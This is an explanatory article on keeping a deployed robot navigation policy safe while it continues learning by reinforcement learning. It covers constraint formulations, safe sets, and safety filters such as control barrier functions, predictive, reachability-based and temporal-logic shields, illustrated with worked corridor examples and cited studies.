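# Adapting a deployed navigation policy by reinforcement learning within safety constraints

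## What changes when a deployed navigation policy keeps learning

A navigation policy is a function, usually a neural network, that turns what a robot senses into a motion command such as a speed and a steering angle. Engineers often train one by reinforcement learning, in which the robot tries actions, a formula scores the results, and an algorithm adjusts the network to make higher-scoring actions more likely. Most of this training happens in a simulator, where a crash does no damage. Engineers then put the finished policy on the robot and usually leave it unchanged. Online fine-tuning instead keeps updating the policy's weights (the numbers inside the network that determine its output) with data from the robot's real work. Because these updates can make the policy worse, the robot also needs control logic, a set of fixed, non-learning rules and controllers that determine which commands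 may reach the motors.

Hu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *CARoL*, trained two driving policies for a ground vehicle in a physics simulator, one on concrete with a tyre friction coefficient of 0.9 and one on grass with 0.4. They then put the vehicle on terrain that matched neither policy's training, a testbed of hundreds of real rocks and boulders where they took the friction to lie between 0.57 and 0.73. Although that range lies between the two training values, the concrete policy reached the goal in only three of five runs, and the grass policy in two. Both policies received sixteen numbers encoding the shape of the terrain, plus the heading error and the speed, but no direct measure of friction, which determines whether the vehicle can climb a given slope or has to go round it.

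The team then trained a third policy directly on the rocks, in ten rounds of eight drives that took about 130 minutes in total. Early on, the vehicle left the field, got stuck halfway or flipped over. In the last two rounds it reached the goal every time, and in the final test it succeeded in all five runs. This is weak evidence that the new policy is better than the concrete policy, which failed two of its five runs. If the two were equally reliable, both failures would fall to the concrete policy by chance 22% of the time. The updates on the real vehicle did not use reward. They pulled the new policy towards a blend of the two simulator policies, with more weight on the one whose simulated physics better predicted 20 hand-driven trials. The method includes no control logic that could have stopped a flip.

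People's behaviour also varies from site to site. Nagahisa, Matsumoto and colleagues (2026) argue in *Performance-Preserving Online Adaptation in Social Navigation via Diffusion Steering* that no simulator fully reproduces the social conventions of the places where robots work. They therefore favour fine-tuning on site, provided the robot keeps avoiding pedestrians while it learns.

### The control loop and the learning loop

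*Cognitively-Grounded On-Device Runtime Learning for Ground Robots in Unknown Physical Environments* (Cai, Mao and Lebiere, 2026) gives enough timings to trace a single control cycle. Its four-legged robot learns to walk to a goal about 30 metres away through a forest it has no map of.

An estimator computes the motion and posture of the robot's body 500 times a second, and an encoder condenses the robot's visual input into 24 numbers. The policy uses both to output a forward speed, a sideways speed and a turning rate 20 times a second. This command is the proposed action. A non-learning planner computes its own command 200 times a second. If the nearest obstacle is at least 1.2 metres away and the body is within 15 centimetres of its normal height, a fixed rule selects the policy's command; otherwise, it selects the planner's. The selected command is the executed action, which a low-level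 controller turns into leg movements.

An intervention occurs each time the rule overrides the policy. The planner here is a backup controller, which does not learn and takes over when the policy nears a limit. Other robots use a safety filter, which checks each proposed action and changes it if necessary.

The fixed parts of the system run faster than the learned policy. Each policy command stays in effect for 50 milliseconds. In that time, the planner computes ten commands, and a robot moving at one metre per second travels five centimetres. The wheeled vehicle in *Beyond Safe Execution* (2026) similarly runs its policy at 10 cycles a second and a conventional controller at 20.

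Learning begins when the robot records what it observed, what it did, what it observed next, and a score. These records go into a replay buffer, a store of past experience. The forest robot's buffers hold up to a million records, about 14 hours of walking at 20 decisions a second. A learning algorithm draws 256 records at a time and uses them to adjust the weights slightly, and later control cycles use the adjusted weights.

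When a deployed policy keeps learning, it determines where the robot goes and therefore what data the next policy learns from. If an update makes the robot avoid a corridor, the robot stops collecting data there, so it can keep avoiding the corridor for a long time even if the update was wrong.

### The basic terms, in one corridor

A delivery robot is three metres from a door, with a trolley parked beside its path. The *state* is everything that affects what happens next: the robot's position and speed, the trolley's position, and the grip of the floor. Sensors usually capture only part of it. An *action* is one command, here "go straight on" or "start going round the trolley". The *reward* is the score for a single step. In this example, each step subtracts 1 point, reaching the door adds 10, and hitting the trolley subtracts 20 and ends the trip.

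The *return* is the sum of rewards over the trip, with each reward multiplied by a discount factor γ for every step of delay. With γ = 0.9, the straight route takes three steps and returns −1 − 0.9 + 0.81 × 10 = 6.2. The detour takes five steps and returns about 3.1, so on a dry floor the robot should go straight.

Many navigation systems split the learning between two networks. The *actor* is the policy and chooses the action. The *critic* estimates the return from taking an action in a given state. Training adjusts the critic until its estimates fit the recorded rewards, and adjusts the actor towards actions the critic rates highly.

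Now someone mops the floor, and the robot slides into the trolley one time in five on the last step of the straight route. The true expected return of going straight falls to about 1.3, well below that of the detour. (The routes break even at a collision chance of about 13%.) A critic trained on dry floors still estimates the straight route's return at 6.2, and a frozen actor still takes that route. Online fine-tuning would correct both networks, but it would have to learn from collisions with the trolley, and that would be unacceptable if the obstacle were a person.

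Real reward formulas have more parts. Cai and colleagues add up five weighted terms. Four cover body stability, distance from obstacles, distance to the goal, and travel speed, and the fifth is a penalty for every step on which the planner has taken over. The weights reflect a designer's judgement of how much each term matters relative to the others.

### Four practices that people confuse

| Practice | What changes after deployment | Where the change happens | What someone can test beforehand |
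|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen policy | No weights | Nowhere | The exact policy that will run |
| Periodic retraining | Weights, in occasional new versions | On another computer, from recorded data | Each new version |
| Online fine-tuning | Weights, repeatedly during service | On the robot or a computer linked to it | The starting policy and the update rule |
| Classical adaptive control | A few parameters of a known model | On the robot, during control | The adjustment rule, over a stated range of parameters |

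Designers can make a frozen policy more robust by varying friction, mass and other properties during simulated training, a technique called domain randomisation. In *Towards Reinforcement Learning for Space Robotics* (2026), a robot trained at a single friction value fell in three of ten forward walks on a wet vinyl sheet, while a version trained on a range of values never fell going forwards. Both slipped going backwards. Too wide a range can spoil the policy. In *Beyond Domain Randomization*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated two-legged robot for loads of up to 20 kilograms and very slippery floors, and it learned to walk on its knees. Some frozen policies also contain an estimator that infers the load or the friction from recent motion. Their behaviour adapts even though their weights do not change, which adds to the confusion over terminology.

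Dai and colleagues' own method retrains the policy periodically. Their robot weighs about 19 kilograms, and its original policy failed every trial with a 15-kilogram load or on an oiled surface. For each condition, they recorded about 30 minutes of motion, fitted a model of the robot's dynamics to it, and retrained the policy inside that model while the robot was idle. The new policies succeeded in four of five trials with the load and in all five on oil. *Learning While Deploying* (2026), which covers fleets of general-purpose robots, objects that such a collect-train-deploy cycle responds slowly when conditions shift. It does, but the delay also gives someone time to test the new policy before the robot uses it around the public.

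In *Efficient Test-Time Adaptation For Robot Policies*, Alfarra, Mazzaglia and colleagues (2026) worked without the delay. They bolted weights to two of a walking robot's calves and let it update its actor for four minutes while it moved. The average score for following speed commands rose modestly, from 89.8 to 98.7 out of a possible 150. Their method uses no rewards during deployment. It keeps the critic from training fixed and adjusts the actor towards actions to which that critic assigns high values. This would fail in the corridor, because the old critic would still assign a high value to the straight route. Alfarra and colleagues accept that changed conditions degrade the critic, but found it still useful for adjusting the actor under the loads and terrains they tried.

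The robot in *AllDayNav* (2026) also kept learning to navigate as it worked in three real environments. *NavCMPO* (2026), however, uses "Online RL Fine-tuning" for a stage run entirely in simulation, where "online" means that the learner generates fresh experience as it trains instead of reading a fixed dataset. Anyone judging safety has to check which sense applies, because a simulator contains no bystanders. A project can also combine learning on the real machine with a fixed policy. In *Beyond Safe Execution*, the vehicle updated its policy as it drove under protective control logic, and the team then froze the policy for its final test.

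Classical adaptive control is much older and narrower. Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Learning in Robotics*, write its typical model as

x(next) = f₁(x) + f₂(x)·u + f₃(x)·θ

where x is the state, u the command, and θ a short list of unknown quantities, such as the effect of a payload. Engineers know the three functions from physics. Only θ is missing, and the controller revises its estimate of θ as the robot moves, using a rule that engineers can often prove stable. Such proofs are hard to get for a neural network with many thousands of weights. The weakness is the assumption that the change fits the model. Brunke and colleagues add that these controllers tend to overfit the latest observations and may never find the true parameter values.

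In a simulated comparison, Dai and colleagues fitted just two numbers, added mass and friction, to recorded motion and trained a policy for the fitted values. The policy succeeded 96% of the time under load but never on the slippery floor, because the fit put the friction at 0.89 when the true value was 0.25. This was retraining rather than adaptive control, but both rely on a model with a few adjustable numbers, so adaptive control could fail in a similar way.

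The approaches also differ in memory. In *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments*, Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) point out that even the newer adaptive controllers, which need no physical model, must relearn conditions they have met before. A network can keep what it has learned about several conditions in its weights, until training on new data erases some of it. This loss, called forgetting, can include safe behaviour.

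### Soft and hard constraints

A rule such as "keep half a metre away from people" can be a hard constraint, which must hold at every moment, or a soft constraint, which limits the average or expected amount of violation and so allows individual violations.

Brunke and colleagues also describe a level in between, where the limit must hold with some probability p at each time step. At 20 steps a second, even p = 0.999 allows one violation every 50 seconds on average.

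The usual formal model of a soft constraint extends the *Markov decision process*, the standard description of a reinforcement learning problem: a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a reward. A *constrained* Markov decision process adds a cost C for undesirable events and a budget d. The policy must then earn the highest expected return it can, subject to

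E[ C₀ + γC₁ + γ²C₂ + … ] ≤ d

where E means the expected value, the average over everything that might happen, and C₀, C₁ and so on are the costs at successive steps.

A limit on average cost permits some rate of serious collisions whenever the cost of a collision is finite and the budget is above zero. Suppose every collision costs 1, the budget is 0.01 per trip, and there is no discounting. A robot that drives into a person at full speed once in 1,000 trips, and touches nothing on the others, has an average cost of 0.001. That is a tenth of the budget, so it could have nine more such collisions in those trips and still comply. The designer might raise the cost of hitting a person to 100. The robot's policy would then average 0.1 and fail, but a policy that hits someone once in 20,000 trips would average 0.005 and pass.

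Discounting can make matters worse. With γ = 0.99 and 20 decisions a second, a collision 30 seconds into a trip has a weight of 0.0024. If the designer measures cost only from the start of the trip, about 400 collisions at that point count as much as one at the start. Coursey and colleagues' version avoids this by requiring the cost to stay within the budget from every state, including the one just before impact.

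Soft constraints suit some limits, such as those on scuffing skirting boards or passing a shelf a little too closely, where the robot's owner probably cares about the average.

Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, formalise the hard version as a *safety-critical* Markov decision process. The designer first lists the failure states by means of a margin function g that is negative in exactly those states. For the half-metre rule, g is the distance to the nearest person minus 0.5. The policy must still earn the highest expected return, but now subject to

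Pr( the robot is never in a failure state ) = 1

The robot with one collision in 1,000 trips fails this test, and so does the one with one in 20,000. Oh and colleagues note that the constrained process becomes the safety-critical one if the budget is exactly zero or the cost is infinite.

### The safe set

A rule that checks only whether the robot is currently in a failure state acts too late. A robot rolling at 1.5 metres per second down a corridor too narrow to turn in, one metre from a closed door, has not hit anything yet, so the rule detects no failure. On a dry floor the robot can brake at 2 metres per second squared and stop in 0.56 metres. On a wet floor it can brake at only 0.5 metres per second squared and needs 2.25 metres to stop, so it will hit the door whatever command it receives.

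The *safe set* consists of the states from which some sequence of commands can keep the robot within its limits indefinitely. On the wet floor, the robot in the corridor has left the safe set but has not yet reached a failure state. Oh and colleagues call such positions no-win scenarios. They define the largest safe set by requiring that every state in it have at least one action that leads only to states in the set. Engineers can check this property one step at a time. An action is safe if every possible next state is in the set.

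Staying safe indefinitely is harder for some robots than for others. A wheeled robot that has stopped five centimetres from the door can stand there all day. A two-legged robot on point feet has to keep balancing, so stopping keeps it safe only if it can also stay upright.

Some authors use the term differently. The "safety set" in Cai and colleagues' forest experiment requires the robot to be at least 1.2 metres from obstacles at the current moment, whatever its speed. At the wet-floor braking rate, a robot heading straight for an obstacle can stop within 1.2 metres only if it is moving at about 1.1 metres per second or less, so a switch at that distance would come too late at higher speeds.

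In the corridor example, the same position and speed are inside the safe set on a dry floor but outside it on a wet one. Changes in the environment that make online fine-tuning worthwhile can therefore also shrink the safe set. Control logic still calibrated for dry-floor braking will pass commands it should block, just when the policy is performing badly and its weights are changing.

### Why learning makes assurance harder

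Learning needs varied data. To test how much variety matters, Dai and colleagues trained their dynamics model on simulated data from different numbers of policies, keeping the total at 40,000 recorded steps. With data from one policy, the retrained robot scored 0.15 on a scale where higher is better. With 50 policies it scored 0.42, and with 320 it scored 0.90. A model trained on one policy's data predicted steady walking for a candidate that collapsed at once in the full simulator. To collect varied data, a real robot must sometimes take actions other than the ones its current policy rates best.

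Continued learning also changes the policy's weights, and Daneshmand, Omar and colleagues (2026) warn in *SLowRL* that the policy may get worse during refinement, temporarily or permanently. They fine-tuned a four-legged robot's trot from a deliberately fragile starting policy and counted falls, collisions and joint-limit violations as failures. Ordinary fine-tuning averaged 14.25 failures per training run. Adding a safety trigger and a recovery policy reduced the average to 7.5, and it reached zero only when the team also restricted updates to a very small subset of the possible weight changes.

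Safety is easiest to assure when a policy's behaviour doesn't change. If a frozen policy completes 3,000 comparable trips without a collision, a standard calculation gives 95% confidence that its true collision rate is below about one in 1,000 trips. That result applies only to the weights that made the trips. Alfarra and colleagues' simulated robots updated their policies every 128 control steps. If the real robot kept to that schedule at 50 steps a second, each version of its policy ran for less than three seconds, which is too short to build a record of its own. And if the safety limits exist only as learned behaviour, Coursey and colleagues observe that meeting a hard constraint requires the policy never to forget any of that behaviour.

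The evidence for safety must therefore apply to something that doesn't change. That could be a frozen, tested version of the policy, a limit on how far updates can change it, or the control logic. In the forest robot, the control logic stays the same across all trips, so engineers can analyse it once, and the analysis holds as long as its assumptions about the floor, the load and the brakes remain true.

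## Writing safety limits and correcting actions that would break them

Control logic can enforce a safety limit only if it can calculate from sensor readings, many times a second, whether the next command would break that limit. "Keep away from people" is too vague for this because it doesn't specify the minimum distance, which part of the robot to measure from, or what should happen when a person approaches the robot.

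### From a requirement to a number

The first step is to define the hazard precisely, and the obvious definition often sets a limit that no robot can always meet. For example, control logic cannot guarantee that a robot will always be at least half a metre from people, because someone can walk up to it while it is standing in a corner. It can guarantee that the robot never drives to within half a metre of a person and that it stands still if someone comes closer.

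The next step is to identify the measurable quantities, which for this hazard are the distance to the nearest obstacle, the robot's speed, and the age of the latest sensor reading. Many designs apply the limit to every obstacle, because a limit that covers only people also depends on recognition software that sometimes misses them. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022), a tutorial that draws mostly on aviation, writes each requirement as a margin that must never be negative, much as Oh and colleagues do. For two aircraft that must stay at least 30 metres apart, the margin is the distance between them minus 30 metres. The margin must also account for stopping so that the filter can act in time.

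Suppose a delivery robot moves at 1.5 metres per second and brakes at 2 metres per second squared. A tenth of a second passes between an obstacle coming into view and the brakes taking hold, and the robot must stop with half a metre to spare. It needs

0.5 + 1.5 × 0.1 + 1.5² / (2 × 2) = 0.5 + 0.15 + 0.5625 = 1.2125 metres

The first term is the required clearance, the second is the distance the robot covers before it starts to brake, and the third is the braking distance. For any speed v and distance d, the limit becomes

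d − 0.5 − 0.1v − v²/4 ≥ 0

which the control logic can check in microseconds. It also works in reverse: with one metre of free space, the robot may travel at up to 1.23 metres per second.

The figure of 1.2125 metres holds only for a perfect sensor and a stationary obstacle. If the sensor can be wrong by 5 centimetres, the robot needs 5 centimetres more. If the obstacle is a person walking towards the robot at 1.4 metres per second, that person covers another 1.19 metres in the 0.85 seconds the robot takes to stop. Together these bring the total to 2.45 metres, about twice the original figure. The delay used in the calculation should be the longest that can occur, including the interval between sensor readings, the computation and the response of the motors. At this speed, every extra tenth of a second of delay adds 15 centimetres to the robot's stopping distance.

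The last step is to write down the operating conditions under which each number holds. Braking at 2 metres per second squared might hold on dry vinyl with up to 40 kilograms on board. On a wet floor where the robot can brake at only 0.5, the 1.2125 metres becomes 2.9. A complete limit therefore includes the floor, the load, the top speed, the maximum age of a sensor reading, and what the robot does when one of these conditions fails. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, likewise lists fresh state estimates with justified error bounds among the things a safety filter needs beyond a correct calculation.

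Hobbs and colleagues describe the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System on F-16 fighters, which has a long service record. When the aircraft is about to hit the ground, the system takes over, rolls the wings level and pulls up. In May 2016 it saved a student pilot who had passed out in a turn. Its designers ranked doing no harm first, not interfering second and preventing collisions third. The system must stay inactive during landing and aerial refuelling, at very low speed, and when a subsystem it depends on has failed. With a faulty navigation unit, for example, it might roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. A delivery robot needs similar exceptions if hard braking could tip a tall load onto someone.

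"Do not interfere" ranks so high because people switch off systems that get in their way. One pilot told researchers that a single false recovery would probably be enough to get the system switched off. A 1995 study tested what pilots would tolerate by having them dive at the ground and trigger the recovery when they felt it was time. The designers concluded that a recovery would not be a nuisance if it began less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment. Safety margins on a ground robot carry the same risk. A robot that needs 2.45 metres of free space at full speed will move slowly for much of the day in a busy corridor, and somebody will be tempted to reduce that distance.

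### Four ways to correct a command

Once the limit exists, a safety filter has to turn a proposed action that would break it into one that does not. Four families of methods do this. (Some filters instead switch to a separate controller, as do two of the three designs that *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) compares.)

| Method | What engineers must supply | Computing cost | Characteristic failure |
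|---|---|---|---|
| Control barrier function | A margin that some command can always keep from running out, and a model of how commands change it | One formula or a small optimisation per cycle | Several limits together leave no permitted command |
| Predictive safety filter | A motion model, obstacle positions, and a safe state in which every plan can end | A larger optimisation per cycle | The solver finds no plan in time |
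| Reachability-based filter | A motion model, a bound on disturbances, and a map | Very heavy in advance, light in service | Late, abrupt corrections, and a table that lags behind a changing scene |
| Temporal-logic shield | Ordered rules, and reliable reports of the events they mention | Heavy in advance if there are many rules, then a table lookup | A wrong report, or rules that together block everything |

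### Control barrier functions

A control barrier function measures how much margin the robot has left, and the filter limits how fast the robot may use it up. The simplest case is a robot with velocity control, which takes a speed as its command and, in the model, reaches that speed at once. Let d be the distance to a stationary obstacle straight ahead and v the speed towards it. The margin is

h = d − 0.5

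Since d shrinks at speed v, the margin changes at the rate dh/dt = −v. The barrier condition requires

dh/dt ≥ −κh

where κ is a rate constant that the engineer chooses, here 1 per second. Substituting gives −v ≥ −(d − 0.5), or

v ≤ d − 0.5

At a distance of 1.3 metres, the robot may approach at no more than 0.8 metres per second. If the policy proposes 1.2, the filter picks the nearest permitted speed, and the executed action is 0.8. (What this gap between proposed and executed actions does to training is a separate problem.)

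The cap tightens as the robot gets closer. Even if the policy keeps proposing 1.2, the margin never falls below 0.8e^(−t), so the robot is at least 0.79 metres from the obstacle after one second, 0.61 after two and 0.54 after three, and it never quite reaches half a metre. In two dimensions, the cap applies only to the part of the velocity that points at the obstacle. A proposal of 1.2 forwards and 0.3 sideways becomes 0.8 forwards, with the sideways part unchanged.

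The general method that Hobbs and colleagues describe applies to any machine whose motion depends linearly on the command. The barrier condition is then a linear inequality in the command, and the filter solves a *quadratic program* to find the command that satisfies every such inequality with the smallest squared change to the proposed command. Computers solve small problems of this kind very quickly. With a single limit, a formula gives the answer, and *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* (Chen, Mestres and colleagues, 2026) uses it instead of a solver. To handle several obstacles, the paper first merges all the margins into one smooth approximation of the smallest. This approximation never exceeds the true smallest margin, but it rules out some positions that are safe. With four obstacles, margins in metres and a smoothing parameter of 5, the merged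 margin can be up to 28 centimetres smaller than the true one.

The robot's braking ability limits the rate constant κ. While the filter holds the robot at its speed cap, v = κh, the robot must decelerate at κv. With κ = 4 per second, the filter would not start slowing a robot travelling at 1.2 metres per second until it was 0.8 metres away, and the robot would then have to brake at 4.8 metres per second squared. If the brakes can deliver only 2 metres per second squared, κ must stay below about 1.7 per second. On the wet floor, κ must stay below 0.42 per second, and the filter has to start slowing the robot from 3.4 metres away. A filter that still assumes dry-floor braking gives no warning of the error.

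Machines that take acceleration as their command need a different margin. Acceleration affects d − 0.5 only by first changing the speed, so the command does not appear in the barrier condition, and the condition cannot be used to correct it. The usual fix is to include speed in the margin, much as the stopping-distance limit does.

Barrier filters typically fail when limits conflict. Suppose a person 1.3 metres ahead walks towards the robot at 1.4 metres per second. The condition becomes v ≤ 0.8 − 1.4, so the robot must reverse at 0.6 metres per second or more. If there is a wall 0.7 metres behind it, with the same clearance and rate constant, the robot may reverse at no more than 0.2 metres per second. No command satisfies both limits, so the quadratic program has no solution. Engineers have to decide in advance what the robot does in such cases. Here they would probably have it stand still,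 which agrees with the limit as reworded above, in which a person's own approach does not count against the robot.

### Predictive safety filters

A predictive filter plans several steps ahead, while a barrier condition concerns only the present instant. The filter works like *model predictive control* (MPC), which solves a planning problem in every cycle, carries out the first command and plans again. In *A predictive safety filter for learning-based racing control* (2021), the filter either applies the proposed command or modifies it in real time, whatever algorithm proposed it.

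Dawood, Shokry and Bennewitz (2024), in *A Dynamic Safety Shield for Safe and Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, give a version for wheeled robots. In each cycle the filter looks for a sequence of commands a₀, a₁, a₂ and so on that minimises

‖a_policy − a₀‖² + ‖a₁‖² + ‖a₂‖² + …

with a weight on each term. The first term keeps the executed command close to the policy's proposal, and the others favour gentle motion afterwards. The sequence must obey a model of how the robot moves, stay within its speed limits, and keep every predicted position more than a set distance from the obstacles. A laser scanner supplies 100 distances all round the robot. The filter divides them into four sectors and uses only the nearest point in each, which keeps the problem small.

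A finite plan shows only that the robot will be safe until the plan ends. To show that the robot can stay safe afterwards, the plan must end in a state where it can safely remain, which for a wheeled robot usually means standing still. The delivery robot takes 0.85 seconds to stop from 1.5 metres per second, so at five steps per second, the rate of Dawood and colleagues' real robot, a plan needs at least five steps. Their model ignores braking time by letting the speed change instantly, so the modelled robot can always stop within one step. That may be accurate enough for a small, slow robot, but it would be dangerous for one carrying a heavy load.

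The plan also consists of separate points, which are 30 centimetres apart at five steps per second and a speed of 1.5 metres per second. A thin pole could stand between two of them. Hobbs and colleagues suggest using finer steps or a slightly stricter limit. Finer steps require more computation, and longer plans are less accurate because errors in the model and the sensors accumulate.

Correction typically fails when the solver can't find a feasible plan. Dawood and colleagues report that this can often happen when there are several obstacles, each with its own hard distance limit. One response is to carry out the last valid plan. If that plan ends at a standstill, the robot stops safely, provided the obstacles behave as the plan assumed. Dawood and colleagues instead removed the hard distance limits and used weights in their place. The consequences depend on who or what sets those weights.

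### Reachability-based filters

Reachability analysis works out in advance, for every state, the smallest margin the robot will ever have if it acts as well as possible from then on. Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*, write this value as

V(s) = min{ g(s), max over a of V(next state after a) }

where g(s) is the margin in the current state. A program starts by setting V equal to g everywhere and applies the formula repeatedly until the numbers stop changing. The states where V is at least zero then make up the largest possible safe set.

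The delivery robot shows the difference between g and V. When it is 1.3 metres from a closed door, in a corridor too narrow to turn in, its current margin, g, is 0.8 metres. At 1.5 metres per second it will travel 0.7125 metres before it stops, so its margin will fall to 0.0875 metres whatever it does, and that is V. At 1.2 metres from the door, g is still 0.7 metres, but V is −0.0125, so the robot can no longer stop without breaking the safety limit.

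Santos, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Updating Robot Safety Representations Online from Natural Language Feedback*, add a worst-case disturbance to the calculation. They assume that the robot always picks the best command while the disturbance pushes it at up to 0.1 metres per second along each axis, in the worst direction. The resulting safe set holds under any real disturbance within that bound. During operation, the filter only has to look up V. While V is positive, the robot executes the policy's command unchanged; otherwise, it executes the command that raises V fastest.

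The lookup is fast because V is computed beforehand, but that computation grows exponentially with the number of state variables. With 100 grid cells per variable, a robot described by two position coordinates and a heading needs a million cells. Adding forward speed and turning rate raises that to ten billion. *Safety with Agency* (2025), which presents a filter for human racing drivers, notes that most kinds of safety filter become hard to construct for systems with many variables and complex dynamics. A neural network can approximate V for such systems and often works well, but Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that the approximation has no formal guarantees.

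Switching only at the boundary leaves the policy free for as long as possible, then overrides it completely. When Nakamura and colleagues tested this on a robot arm picking up an open bag, the switching filter prevented spills but also stopped the arm from lifting the bag. They then used V as a barrier function, requiring the next state's value to be at least a fixed fraction of the current one. (For the velocity-controlled robot at 20 commands a second, a fraction of 0.95 gives exactly the 0.8 metre-per-second cap.) With this change, the arm finished the task safely in 80% of trials, up from 38%. The result comes from an arm with cameras, so it is only indirect evidence about navigation, though a robot that brakes hard at every doorway has a similar problem.

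### Shields built from temporal-logic rules

Some limits depend on what happened earlier. Take the rule "enter the crossing only after it is reported clear", for a robot that has to cross a forklift lane. Its position, its speed and every distance may be identical just before and just after the report arrives, yet the command to drive on is forbidden in the first case and permitted in the second. *Temporal logic* is a notation for such ordered rules. This one reads

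(not enter) W clear

where W, "weak until", means that the left side must hold until the right side becomes true, and for ever if it never does.

A program can translate the rule into an *automaton*, a small machine with a few states that changes state when certain events occur. In this version the robot needs a new report for every crossing:

| Current state | Event | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting | The policy proposes a command that would take the robot into the lane | The shield blocks it, the robot stops at the line, and the state stays Waiting |
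| Waiting | A sensor reports the lane clear | The state becomes Cleared |
| Cleared | A sensor reports the lane occupied, or the last report expires | The state returns to Waiting |
| Cleared | The policy proposes the same command | The shield lets it through, and the state becomes Crossing |
| Crossing | The robot leaves on the far side | The state returns to Waiting |

If the robot arrives at the line and the policy proposes 0.8 metres per second forwards, the shield changes the speed to zero. Two seconds later the report comes in, the policy proposes 0.8 again, and the robot drives.

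The automaton contains no physics, so someone has to define its events in terms of how the real robot moves. At 1.5 metres per second, the delivery robot needs 0.71 metres to stop. If the shield blocks the command only when the front wheels reach the line, the robot will stop inside the lane. "Enter" therefore has to mean passing the last point at which the robot can still stop short of the lane. The report that the lane is clear must also remain valid until the robot reaches the far side. For a three-metre lane, that takes about 2.5 seconds from that point, so a one-second guarantee is too short.

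Looking up the state takes almost no computation, but building the table can take a lot. A site with ten such crossings, each with three states, has 59,049 combinations, which the designer must combine with the robot's possible positions. The rules can also contradict each other. "Never stop in the lane" and "never leave the lane while a person stands at the exit" are each sensible, but together they leave a robot halfway across with no permitted command if someone is at the exit. Engineers can search the combined automaton for such dead ends before deployment and block the commands that lead to them, in this case by making the robot wait to cross until the exit is also free. This search does not protect against sensor errors, such as reporting a clear lane when a forklift is coming.

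Writing safety rules as short scenarios suits people who know the site but not the mathematics. In *Enforcing Specific Behaviours via Constrained DRL and Scenario-Based Programming*, Corsi, Yerushalmi and colleagues write each rule as a scenario that can request, wait for or block events. An event occurs only if some scenario requests it and none blocks it. One of their rules for a small wheeled robot counts left turns of 30 degrees and blocks the seventh in a row, which would take the robot past a half-turn. Although these rules are written as hard constraints, training treats them as soft ones. A blocked event only adds to a cost, whereas a shield would prevent it, and Corsi and colleagues say that a cost of zero is almost impossible to achieve.

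Fawn and Scheutz (2025), in *Achieving Safe Control Online through Integration of Harmonic Control Lyapunov-Barrier Functions*, use logical rules to control continuous motion. The rules can require a robot to stay out of a rectangle during a stated period, or to reach one during that period. A program converts them into a function over a grid that is 0 at the goal, 1 in the forbidden areas and changes smoothly in between. The filter corrects the policy's velocity whenever it would not reduce the function's value fast enough. They demonstrated this on a simulated arm moving across a table, and warn that a rule covering only a short interval may expire before the computer has finished calculating the function.

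### Filters that leave the robot stuck

A safety filter only has to prevent collisions, so it can work as intended even if the robot never reaches its goal. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (Mestres, Chen and colleagues, 2025) analyses what happens when a barrier filter corrects a controller that would reach its goal from any starting point if there were no obstacles. The filtered robot can stop far from the goal, at points where the original controller would have kept moving. It can also circle for ever or drift further and further away.

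Suppose the goal lies behind a wide shelf with a flat front, and the controller always steers straight at the goal. At the edge of the clearance zone, the filter removes the part of the velocity that points into the shelf. The remaining sideways part carries the robot along the front until it is directly opposite the goal. There the whole velocity points into the shelf, so the filter removes all of it and the robot comes to rest. If someone nudges the robot a few centimetres to the left, the sideways part brings it back.

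A round pillar produces the same kind of point, but it is unstable if the controller treats all directions alike. The robot stops only if it arrives exactly in line with the pillar and the goal, and a small nudge then frees it. From anywhere else, it slides round the pillar. For motion in a plane with one obstacle of finite size, Mestres and colleagues prove that the number of these points is always odd. There is therefore always at least one, and the best possible result for a designer is a single unstable point.

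They also prove that the points lie exactly on the boundary of the safe set and do not depend on the choice of barrier function or rate constant. If an engineer raises κ because a robot gets stuck at a shelf, the robot will therefore reach the same spot sooner. The points do depend on the controller that feeds the filter, so online fine-tuning may free the robot from one shelf and trap it at another. The proof that the filter keeps the robot in the safe set holds for any policy, so it still holds after each update, but an analysis of where the robot gets stuck applies only to the policy that engineers analysed.

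Chen and colleagues propose tuning the controller and the filter together. Their program simulates the filtered robot from 512 random starting points and measures how far it stays from the goal. It then adjusts the controller, the rate constant, and the weights that determine which direction of correction counts as smallest. Every adjustment must leave the controller able to reach the goal on open ground. In a scene with five elliptical obstacles, the original combination had three stable resting points and one unstable one. After tuning, only unstable ones remained, and every simulated trajectory reached the goal without leaving the safe set. With a single round obstacle, tuning turned a stable resting point into what appears to be an unstable one.

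These were simulated points moving in a plane under linear controllers, which are far simpler than a neural network with a camera. Chen and colleagues leave nonlinear systems to future work, so the remedy is promising for learned navigation policies but not yet ready to use. For predictive filters, *Stability Mechanisms for Predictive Safety Filters* (Milios, Wabersich and colleagues, 2024) adds conditions that guarantee convergence as well as safety, and demonstrates them on a driver-assistance task in which a car follows a reference path.

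Until such guarantees cover learned policies, a deployed robot needs a way to detect that it is stuck. In training, Dawood and colleagues end an attempt if the robot has not moved for 30 consecutive steps, or six seconds at five steps a second. A deployed robot could use the same test to call for a different planner or a person, which is especially important if it has stopped in front of a fire exit.

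### Who may change a limit during service

When someone spills coffee, unrolls an exercise mat or tapes off an aisle during the day, the limits that engineers wrote before deployment no longer cover everything people care about. The F-16 system allows a small amount of adjustment. The pilot can turn it off or choose between a normal setting and a minimum setting, which shrinks the safety buffers for low-level flying and gives less protection. Because there are only two settings, engineers can analyse both in advance.

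Santos and colleagues let people add limits in ordinary language, such as telling the robot to avoid the area surrounded by caution tape. A vision-language model, a neural network that relates text to images, marks that area in the camera picture, and software projects it onto the floor map as a new forbidden zone. The filter then recomputes its reachability table, starting from the old one to save time because most of the values have not changed. In a test on a real wheeled robot with a top speed of 0.5 metres per second, the robot stayed out of the taped area. The trip took 26 seconds, compared with 18 for a planner that drove straight through the tape, and the filter overrode the planner 29% of the time.

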